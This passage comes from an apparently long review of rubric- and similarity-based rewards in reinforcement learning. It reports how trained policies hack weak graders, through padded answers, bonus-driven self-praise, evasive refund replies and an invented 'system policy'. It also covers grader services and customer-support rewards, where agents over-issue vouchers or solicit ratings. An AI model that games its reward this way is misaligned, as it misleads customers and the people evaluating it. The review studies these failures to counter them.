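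$$E(t)=\frac{\sum_{c\in J_t}w_c}{\sum_{c\in N_t}w_c}$$

Here $N_t$ is the set of newly credited criteria across all prompts, $J_t$ is the subset that the whole panel rejects, and $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$.

With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, without an upward trend. The rise is more informative than the level, because a noisy grader would wrongly credit some new criteria at each checkpoint even if the policy never changed. More capable policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise under the weak medical grader.

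The medical policy trained with the weak grader still improved. The panel's reward for it rose from 0.25 to 0.38, then slipped to 0.36 at step 450. On 1,000 HealthBench prompts graded by GPT-4.1, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. The paper describes this as losing 25% of the gain, but its figures give 19%. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and lost almost nothing afterwards. A developer using the weak grader could not have told from the training reward when to stop.

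Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to classify 53,447 criteria that graders had wrongly credited. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements, such as two items from a required list of three. In 35%, the answer only implied what the criterion required, or gave a recommendation without the required reason. In the remaining 29%, it gave a related idea or the right general topic instead of the exact claim. The strong grader made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria could reduce the largest group of mistakes, though the study did not test this.

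### Gaps in the rubric

A better grader only helps if the rubric describes a good answer. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong grader against those from the base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before this training, once with the rubric and once without it. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they didn't. Both comparisons produced a majority winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

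The judges who did not see the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain much of this. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, made up 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. Training raised the share of the first kind that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5% and lowered the share of the second kind from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

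The judges without the rubric were still told to rate conciseness and to mark down a long answer with several errors below a shorter one that was fully accurate. Because these instructions penalise padding and the rubric rewards coverage, they will naturally lead to different scores for long answers. The instructions also tied the factual rating to the number of false claims, with five or more earning the lowest mark. As answers to a prompt met more of the criteria for presence, they contained more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed. The factual rating may therefore have fallen because the policy made more claims, rather than because each claim became less reliable, though a patient would still read more false statements.

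The effect was smaller with rubrics that penalise more. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to checks for errors and unwanted content. On its prompts, the overall rating fell by 0.24 points, and the judges without the rubric preferred the base model in 57% of the comparisons that produced a winner under both methods. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once, so differences of this size could partly reflect chance in training.

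### Coverage rises while appropriateness falls

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) found a similar reversal with different models and repeated each main run three times. It trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps on medical rubrics, using the ordinary weighted sum. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored the answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria. *Coverage* is the score on the detailed criteria for each prompt. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

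Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer became almost four times as long. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in verbose text. In a repeat of the experiment scored on 300 prompts, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

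The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a concrete item from the checklist, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, and adding an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3. A paraphrase with the same meaning raised it by 1.1, so the effects of the deletion and the added test were indistinguishable from noise. As with the evasive refund reply, easy criteria in a weighted sum can make up for a missing answer. The test needs no training, so a developer could run it on a rubric before starting reinforcement learning.

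Rubric training did more harm on some kinds of prompt than on others. The table gives results for policies trained on four kinds of prompt. Here, DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged appropriateness by four general criteria, such as whether the answer addresses the main request first. Two judges also compared the answers without a rubric. The percentages exclude ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

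| Prompts | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges almost always preferred the trained model's writing, but the study does not explain the improvement. In science, they gave nearly opposite verdicts on the same answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the trained model's more complete answers to be worth their length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. With only one judge, an audit's conclusion about science would have depended on which one the researchers picked.

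### How well the reference graders match people

All these audits measure "true" quality with a stronger, or at least different, language model. Mahmoud and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* report no human ratings of the trained models' answers. Stiennon and colleagues, by contrast, had human labellers compare summaries from over-optimised policies.

The human evidence concerns how well the judges apply criteria to other models' answers. Mahmoud and colleagues collected about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels from experts in each field, for answers written by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. They measured the judges' agreement with these labels using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the passing and failing labels. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training grader scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3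 and 74.5.

By this test, the panel was no better than the strong grader it was supposed to check. The two could still make different mistakes, as an audit requires, but the labels do not show that the panel is right when it disagrees with the grader. GPT-4o-mini was also only a few points behind on GPT-4's answers, yet the exploitation rate rose steadily when a policy trained against it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro's judgements with 60,896 physician labels. On a similar measure, the model scored 0.62, and the average physician scored 0.65 against other physicians. Its weakest result was on criteria about complex responses, where it scored 0.45 and physicians scored 0.57. This is a concern because the answers produced after training were so long.

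Appropriateness in medicine also fell when other judges scored it, by 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.3 with GPT-5.6-luna and 8.2 with Doubao-lite, which comes from the same family as the training grader. These scores support the direction of the medical result fairly well, but they don't establish its size.

### Which biases a policy learns

Real graders have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added one known bias at a time. Their reward was

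$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary grader's score and $b$ is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 if not. The four features were certain words, a certain layout, a phrase of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, one of instructions and one of health questions, and tracked the clean score separately.

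The policy learned the bias in six of the eight runs, where the clean score stopped rising or fell while the biased one kept climbing. In the other two, it did not learn to add blessings to answers about instructions or to use the rewarded layout in health answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the policy rarely produced these features to begin with. This is plausible because under GRPO a bonus has no effect when none of the answers in a group has the feature. If one answer in a thousand contains a blessing, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 answers will include one.

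In the other runs, exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. On the instruction dataset, it began at step 116 for the chosen words, 301 for the layout and 478 for self-praise. Exploitation began sooner if the feature tended to occur in good answers early in training, because ordinary improvement then made the feature more common too, though six runs are few to establish this pattern. Once exploitation began, it seemed to spread faster when the policy could produce the feature more easily. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B used the words every time and praised itself 95% of the time, but got the layout right only 66% of the time. The layout bias also spread most slowly.

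Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered scores below those of the untrained model on two benchmarks. On an instruction-following benchmark, the untrained model scored 31.7, the model trained with the clean reward scored 33.3, and the model trained with the bonus scored 23.7. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1. But on Arena-Hard, where a model compares two answers, the policy that had learned to praise itself during instruction-following training scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 for clean training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge rewarded the same patterns, in which case this kind of benchmark could hide the damage.

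These biases were also unusually strong. The researchers counted a clean score above 0.5 as success, so one feature could raise the reward as much as turning a worthless answer into an acceptable one. The experiments show that a policy can find a hidden preference, and they show roughly what makes it easier to find, but a weaker preference might take much longer. The clean score also came from a language model. Five authors separately checked whether the shortcuts were visible in the answers around the time exploitation began.

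### Making criteria hold together

If easy criteria can make up for a missing answer, an obvious remedy is to stop adding them up one by one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, which sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if everything in it holds. With $q_i=1$ when an answer complies with criterion $i$, the reward is

$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k\tilde w_k},\qquad \tilde w_k=\sum_{i\in I_k}|w_i|$$

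where $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$. In the refund example, suppose that the status of the refund and its arrival time form one group, worth 11 points, and the other criteria form a second group, worth 9. The evasive reply then scores 0.45 and the reference reply 0.55, which reverses their order. A language model does the grouping before training and rewrites each group as a short description. It also adds a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that voids the whole group.

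The table gives the medical results for Qwen3-4B.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty with β = 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Weighted sum, extra criterion on staying in scope | 34.2 | 33.7 |
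| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, extra criterion on staying in scope | 43.1 | 35.3 |

ProRubric raised appropriateness by 10.8 points over the weighted sum without reducing coverage. This recovered less than 40% of the loss, and the untrained model still scores far higher on appropriateness. Having the grader read the whole rubric and give one overall score, which Gunjal and colleagues had already tried, worked just as well in medicine and needs no grouping. In science, it recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric.

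Shortening the answers alone did not help. With half the length limit, answers averaged 6,800 characters, compared with 9,800 for ProRubric, but were still less appropriate than ProRubric's. The low coverage under the KL penalty suggests that the penalty protected appropriateness mainly by preventing the policy from learning.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the damage to the weighted sum, and Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to what the rubrics leave out. The results in the table support both explanations. Grouping the original criteria raised appropriateness by 8.9 points, and keeping the weighted sum but adding one criterion about scope and relevance raised it by 8.2. The new criterion is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria, so some of that gain comes from training the model on what the test measures. Making both changes helped more than either alone.

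ProRubric requires one extra round of rubric writing per prompt, and the researchers did not measure its effect on grading costs. ProRubric also scored 1.8 points lower than the weighted sum on a benchmark of research questions, where broad coverage is the aim. When all criteria were put in a single group, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of sampled answers, which shows how strictness can weaken the training signal. Even ProRubric deducted only 2.2 points when an answer lost its most important advice.

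A simpler use of the rubric may be better than any of these rewards. The researchers also used SFT to train a model on a released set of answers, each the highest-scoring of six on its rubric. This model scored 66.3 on appropriateness, higher than the untrained model, and its HealthBench coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. However, it lost about five points on each of two tests of medical and scientific knowledge, while ProRubric stayed about the same on one and improved on the other. As with BLEU, developers should compare against SFT before concluding that reinforcement learning was worth the effort.

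### Changing the criteria during training

Yang and colleagues keep the weighted sum but drop a random subset of the rubric's criteria at each step. All answers to a prompt lose the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. If the apology criterion is dropped half the time, a policy that has learned to apologise in every reply is rewarded for it only the other half. Dropout doesn't change which answers score higher on average, but it adds noise, most of all for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition for why dropout helps, not as an established explanation.

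The table gives the scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the 8-billion-parameter policy. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria removed | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout adds no grader calls, and the reward on the full training rubric stayed within about two points of the original. Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. The best checkpoint from ordinary training scored 31.2 in science, well above the late scores with dropout, and 67.5 in medicine, slightly above them. Dropout is therefore most useful when looking for the peak is impractical. The gains were less consistent for smaller models, and removing 50% of the criteria did not help the smallest one in medicine. Removing 60% made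 the 8-billion-parameter medical policy slightly worse than no dropout. Each condition had one run.

POW3R, a published alternative, gives more weight to the criteria that best distinguish the answers in a group. It too did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, with a late medical score of 27.0. Yang and colleagues suggest that it concentrates training on the criteria the policy is already learning to exploit. Removing similar criteria together worked better than removing them independently, because a near-duplicate left in the rubric can keep rewarding the same shortcut.

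### Knowing when to stop

Finding the best checkpoint normally requires the expensive second grader. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no grader at all. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and then measure how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric:

$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|o|}\big(\log\pi_\theta(o\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(o\mid x,C)\big)\Big],\qquad o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,C)$$

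Here $x$ is the prompt, $C$ is the rubric, and $|o|$ is the number of tokens in answer $o$. The value is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write when given it. The value rose and fell with the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other in every run.

For the three sizes of policy trained with the weak medical grader, stopping at this signal's peak left the panel's reward at most 0.13% below its best. Stopping at the training reward's peak left it between 0.45% and 1.81% below, so the benefit of using the signal was small by the panel's measure. The signal also can't reveal a gap in the rubric, since it measures how closely the policy follows that rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the signal kept improving to the end, although judges who did not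 see the rubric preferred the base model.

### Attacking the rubric first

Gaps in a rubric are easier to fix before training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to write bad answers that pass every criterion and another to confirm that the answers are bad. A third model then revises the rubric so that each bad answer fails, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the rubric asks only for the capital of France, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks until the revision adds a check that catches the error.

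On nine sets of answer pairs, the revised rubrics picked the preferred answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in a single step. In reinforcement learning, the revised rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three policies. The training results matter more, because accuracy on existing answers poorly predicted how well Huang and colleagues' checker worked in training. The method can find only the faults that its own judge can detect.

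## Graders in fine-tuning services and customer support

OpenAI and Microsoft have offered reinforcement learning as an online service. The developer uploads prompts and defines a grader, and the service trains the model on the grader's scores. The documentation for these services shows which graders developers could use, but it gives no results from training on ROUGE or BLEU. Evidence about results comes from companies that tested trained models on their own customers.

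### The graders on offer

OpenAI's *Graders* describes five main types of grader. Each can read the model's answer and any extra fields the developer stored with the prompt, such as a reference answer.

| Type | Score |
|---|---|
| String check | 1 if the text equals, differs from or contains a stored string, depending on the setting, and 0 otherwise |
| Text similarity | ROUGE, BLEU, GLEU, METEOR or approximate string matching against a reference |
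| Score model | A number from a language model that follows the developer's grading prompt |
| Python | A number from the developer's own code |
| Multigrader | The result of a formula applied to other graders' scores |

OpenAI also offers an embedding comparison, but only for testing models, not training them. A Python grader can run for up to two minutes and use standard ROUGE and BLEU libraries, but it has no network access. If the code fails, the answer scores 0.

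Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* described nearly the same graders in May 2026, including ROUGE and BLEU. Its example multigrader averages a BLEU score for a summary with a string check on a label. Microsoft was also testing an endpoint grader, which sends the answer to a remote server for scoring.

### Advice on open-ended answers

OpenAI's guidance on grading open-ended answers is inconsistent. OpenAI describes text similarity as useful for open-ended responses, for example when experts have written reference answers in paragraphs. In the design tips on the same page, it recommends using a language model to judge rich, open-ended answers. The second recommendation fits the evidence on paraphrases better, although a model grader also makes mistakes.

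OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives a worked example of a model that answers questions about a company's security policy. A string check scores its label ("yes", "no" or "needs review"), and a language model scores its explanation. According to the guide, the method works best when experts with the same information independently reach the same answer. Two support agents who can see the payment record should agree on whether a refund went out, but they would rarely word the reply alike. This suggests checking the refund status with code and using a more flexible grader for the wording.

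To detect reward hacking, OpenAI advises developers to compare the model grader's scores with expert ratings. The same comparison would work for ROUGE.

The service keeps only the three checkpoints with the highest validation reward, which comes from the same grader used in training. If the policy has learned to exploit that grader, those three may be the worst affected, and the service may already have discarded a better one. Developers can avoid this by pausing the job to save and test a checkpoint themselves. Microsoft suggests that the model may be hacking the reward if training and validation rewards diverge significantly, but this check would not detect a shortcut that works on any prompt, because both rewards would rise together.

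### OpenAI's service is closing

OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the timetable for ending new fine-tuning jobs. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start. On 2 July, OpenAI also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to create new jobs from 6 January 2027.

Evals, OpenAI's platform for testing models with graders, closes earlier. As of 18 November 2026, OpenAI listed it as read-only and still due to shut down on 30 November.

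Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's fine-tuning service may have already ended. In June, the service supported it only for o4-mini, which OpenAI planned to shut down on 23 October along with its fine-tuned version. OpenAI's November list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes o4-mini, which suggests the shutdown went ahead. Developers can still build the same graders in other training software.

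### A combined grader for the refund reply

In the earlier refund example, ROUGE-L scored the false negated copy far above the true paraphrase. Suppose the developer adds a record check $c$, which is 1 if the reply's statement about the refund agrees with the payment record and 0 if the statement is false or missing. The developer could combine $c$ with the ROUGE-L score $s$ by using the product $cs$ or the average $(c+s)/2$ as the reward. The table shows both rewards, with the GRPO advantages in brackets.

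| Reply | Record check | ROUGE-L | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated copy (false) | 0 | 0.929 | 0 (−0.81) | 0.464 (−0.06) |
| Paraphrase (true) | 1 | 0.222 | 0.222 (−0.03) | 0.611 (+0.42) |
| Fragments | 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 (+1.64) | 0.850 (+1.19) |
| Deflection | 0 | 0 | 0 (−0.81) | 0 (−1.55) |

Both formulas now rank the false reply below the true paraphrase. The product scores the false reply zero, while the average still gives it 0.464 for its wording. This difference matters most when every reply in a group fails the check. If the policy writes the negated copy once and the deflection three times, the product is zero for all four replies and provides no training signal. The average gives the negated copy an advantage of +1.73, so training would reinforce a fluent false statement.

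The result of averaging also depends on the weights. If the text score has more than about 59% of the weight, the negated copy scores higher than the paraphrase. A developer can easily cause this by accident, since a plain average of the record check, ROUGE-L, ROUGE-2 and BLEU gives the false reply 0.569 and the true one 0.326.

Multiplication has drawbacks too. It goes against OpenAI's advice to use scores that rise smoothly as answers improve. It also doesn't correct ROUGE's bias toward fragments, because the text score still determines the ranking of the replies that pass.

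The harder problem is finding out what the reply claims. One solution is to have the model return the refund status in a separate field next to the reply:

```python
from rouge_score import rouge_scorer

scorer = rouge_scorer.RougeScorer(["rougeL"])

def grade(sample, item):
    answer = sample["output_json"]
    if answer["status"] != item["refund_status"]:
        return 0.0
    result = scorer.score(item["reference_answer"], answer["reply"])
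    return result["rougeL"].fmeasure
```

Because the code has no network access, the developer must store `refund_status` with each prompt before training. The stored value should be the status when the customer sent the message. An endpoint grader could look up the payment system during training, but the refund may have gone through since the message was sent.

This code compares only the status field with the record, so the policy can put "issued" in the field, write to the customer that "the refund was not issued today", and still score 0.929. The developer could close this loophole by having a program write the sentence about the refund from the field and the model write the rest of the reply. Alternatively, a model grader could compare the whole reply with the record, but the policy might then learn to exploit that grader.

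### Measuring what happens to the customer

An accurate reply can still leave a problem unsolved, so companies also commonly track whether the customer marks the problem as solved, reopens the ticket or contacts support again, needs a transfer to a person, and reports being satisfied.

These outcomes are hard to use directly as a GRPO reward because a real customer receives only one reply to each message. Developers can instead train on other scores and then run an A/B test, which randomly assigns customers to the old or the new system.

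*Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) first described OlaMind, ByteDance's customer service model, in October 2025. ByteDance trained the model with SFT on reasoning and service strategies drawn from expert agents' conversations, then with GRPO in two stages.

The final reward is a weighted sum that includes neither ROUGE nor BLEU. Dialogue quality, policy compliance, tool use and a rubric for each prompt have a weight of 1 each, as do checks on length, prohibited terms and business risks such as promising too much. Following the required format has a weight of 0.2. A hallucination, such as an invented fact, subtracts 3 points. A perfect answer scores 6.2, so an otherwise perfect answer with a detected hallucination still scores 3.2. As with the averaged refund grader, good service can partly offset a false statement.

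The first stage of reinforcement learning rewarded service quality without the penalties for risk and hallucination. The resulting model invented a "system policy" to explain why part of an app was missing, and hallucinated on 38.1% of the test cases for this fault. After the second stage, the rate fell to 19.7% and the dialogue quality score fell from 4.25 to 4.03 out of 5.

### What OlaMind's live test controls

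Gao, Shen and colleagues randomly assigned half of the users to OlaMind and half to the existing system, which also used a language model. The resolution rate is the share of sessions that users marked as resolved, and the transfer rate is the share passed to human staff.

| Setting | Sessions | Change in resolution | Change in transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community support | 14,100 | +28.92% | −6.08% |
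| Livestream support | 8,800 | +18.42% | −7.12% |
| Average of the two | – | +23.67% | −6.6% |

The headline figures are the plain averages in the last row of the paper's results table. The table gives only changes, not the underlying rates, so it doesn't show how many more customers got help.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that easier problems or a different season explain the gains. But the test compares two whole systems, which differ in their training data and starting model as well as the reward. Gao, Shen and colleagues also tested the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and it raised resolution by 11.79% in community support and 8.10% in livestream support. The final model's larger gains suggest that the later training helped, but that training included another round of SFT, and the researchers did not report a direct live comparison of the two models.

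Resolution sometimes improved while transfers got worse. When community support was broken down into 14 kinds of request, resolution rose for all of them, but transfers also rose for two. For one of those two, resolution rose 43% and transfers rose 1.21%.

### Training with simulated customers

Because a simulated customer can have the same problem any number of times, GRPO can compare several conversations about it. Researchers at Meituan used this approach in InteractCS-RL, which Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, described in February 2026. A language model plays customers with different personalities in disputes over food deliveries, and it rates its satisfaction at the end. For turn $t$ of a conversation, the reward before normalisation is

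$$R_t=S+P_t-\lambda v_t$$

Here $S$ is the customer's final satisfaction, $P_t$ is a model grader's score for how well the turn follows service principles, and $v_t$ is 1 if the agent gives the customer a voucher and 0 otherwise. The program raises the penalty $\lambda$ when the agent gives out too many vouchers and lowers it when the agent gives out few. The target is vouchers in fewer than 30% of conversations.

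The penalty is needed because an agent can raise satisfaction by giving out vouchers. Without it, a 7-billion-parameter model gave vouchers in 38.8% of conversations, compared with 30.8% with the full method, and satisfaction was slightly lower, at 2.60 out of 5 compared with 2.74. A 14-billion-parameter model did better still, scoring 3.05 with vouchers in 27.5% of conversations in the harder of two test settings. After SFT alone, the same model scored 2.15 and gave vouchers in 45.0%.

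Simulated customers provide the satisfaction scores in both training and testing, so the policy may have learned to score well with them rather than to satisfy real people. Gao, Zhang and colleagues also used $\tau^2$-bench, a test with simulated users in which the agent must make the right changes to a database. The 14-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 44.7% to 47.4% on retail tasks, from 16.0% to 28.0% on airline tasks and from 17.5% to 24.6% on telecom tasks. These gains are better evidence that the agent learned to solve problems, but the test involved no real customers. OlaMind was tested with real customers, but that test provides less evidence about which part of the training worked.

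### The closest test of imitating support staff

No published deployment appears to have trained a support model on ROUGE and compared that reward with the number of customer problems it solved. The closest case is *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* by Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), who trained an agent to answer questions about a company's referral programme. They tested a reward for matching operators' answer templates, but their automated judge did not simply count shared words.

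They first checked whether operators' replies were suitable references. The company's knowledge base and tool records fully supported 74.8% of the 8,680 factual claims in the replies. The rest may have been true, since operators could see customer records that the agent could not, but rewarding the agent for repeating them would teach it to make claims it could not verify.

The final reward therefore multiplies two scores. Leaving out smaller bonuses and penalties, it is

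$$R=p\,(0.3+0.7c)$$

where $p$ measures how well the evidence that the agent retrieved supports its claims, and $c$ measures how many of the operator's verified claims the answer covers. If the evidence supports nothing in the answer, this part of the reward is zero. In an earlier experiment, a reward for coverage alone led to hallucinations in 76.7% of text answers. Like ROUGE recall, that reward did not penalise additions.

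For nine days, the company randomly assigned customers to different agents. One was trained with a reward that included the template matching, and another was trained with the final reward.

| | With template matching | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred in comparisons guided by the templates, without ties | 74.2% | 25.8% |
| Hallucinations in text answers (offline test) | 23.5% | 8.6% |
| Conversations closed without an operator | 78.6% | 84.4% |
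| Change in operator time per customer | −11.0% | −28.6% |

With almost 3,800 customers in each group, the difference of 5.8 points in closed conversations is far too large to be due to chance. An agent can therefore match operators' answers more closely and still need their help more often. The agent with template matching also made more unsupported claims, so the way it presented answers may not have caused the difference. The result is a reason for caution about rewards based on stored replies, but it doesn't measure the effect of a ROUGE reward.

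### When outcome measures mislead

A conversation can also end without an operator because the customer gave up. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) counts a session as automated if the customer does not reply before a time limit, and treats any later message as a new session. Operators in the study therefore also rated the correctness of resolutions without knowing which system had produced them.

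A constructed example with 100 customers shows how far the measures can diverge:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| System solves the problem | 60 | 55 |
| System transfers the customer | 30 | 15 |
| Customer gives up | 10 | 30 |
| Closed without a person | 70 | 85 |

If staff solve every problem they receive, the number of customers helped falls from 90 to 70 under the new system, even though it looks better on transfers and automation.

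Repeat contacts can reveal some of these failures. In a later test of the final agent, Stoianov and colleagues found that the share of customer conversations closed without an operator rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, while repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. This makes it less likely that the agent simply drove people away. However, some customers never come back, and others come back too late to count. If a reply falsely promises a refund within five days, the customer may not notice until after the 48 hours, and could mark the problem as solved or report high satisfaction right after reading it.

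Agents can also influence ratings directly. In one of the OlaMind paper's reference replies, the agent answers a question about verifying accounts, then asks the customer for a good rating and sends love. The rubric penalizes such requests as irrelevant, but a reward based only on ratings could encourage them.

Transferring a customer to a human can be the right outcome, because some customers need a person. If the reward only penalises transfers, a policy can learn to keep those customers in the conversation. A policy can also learn to transfer too readily. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a food-delivery support agent on preferences built from a small set of corrected mistakes. It learned to hand customers over immediately and passed only 15.1% of simulated cases.

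It also matters whether a company counts actual transfers or replies that mention them. In a live test, *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) found that the share of replies offering to connect the user to a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, while the rate of actual transfers barely changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%. A grader that reads only the replies would have greatly overstated the drop in transfers.

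For actions such as refunds, a program can check the result itself. In the simulated tests for CARE, the program checks whether the refund or cancellation took place, regardless of what the agent told the customer.
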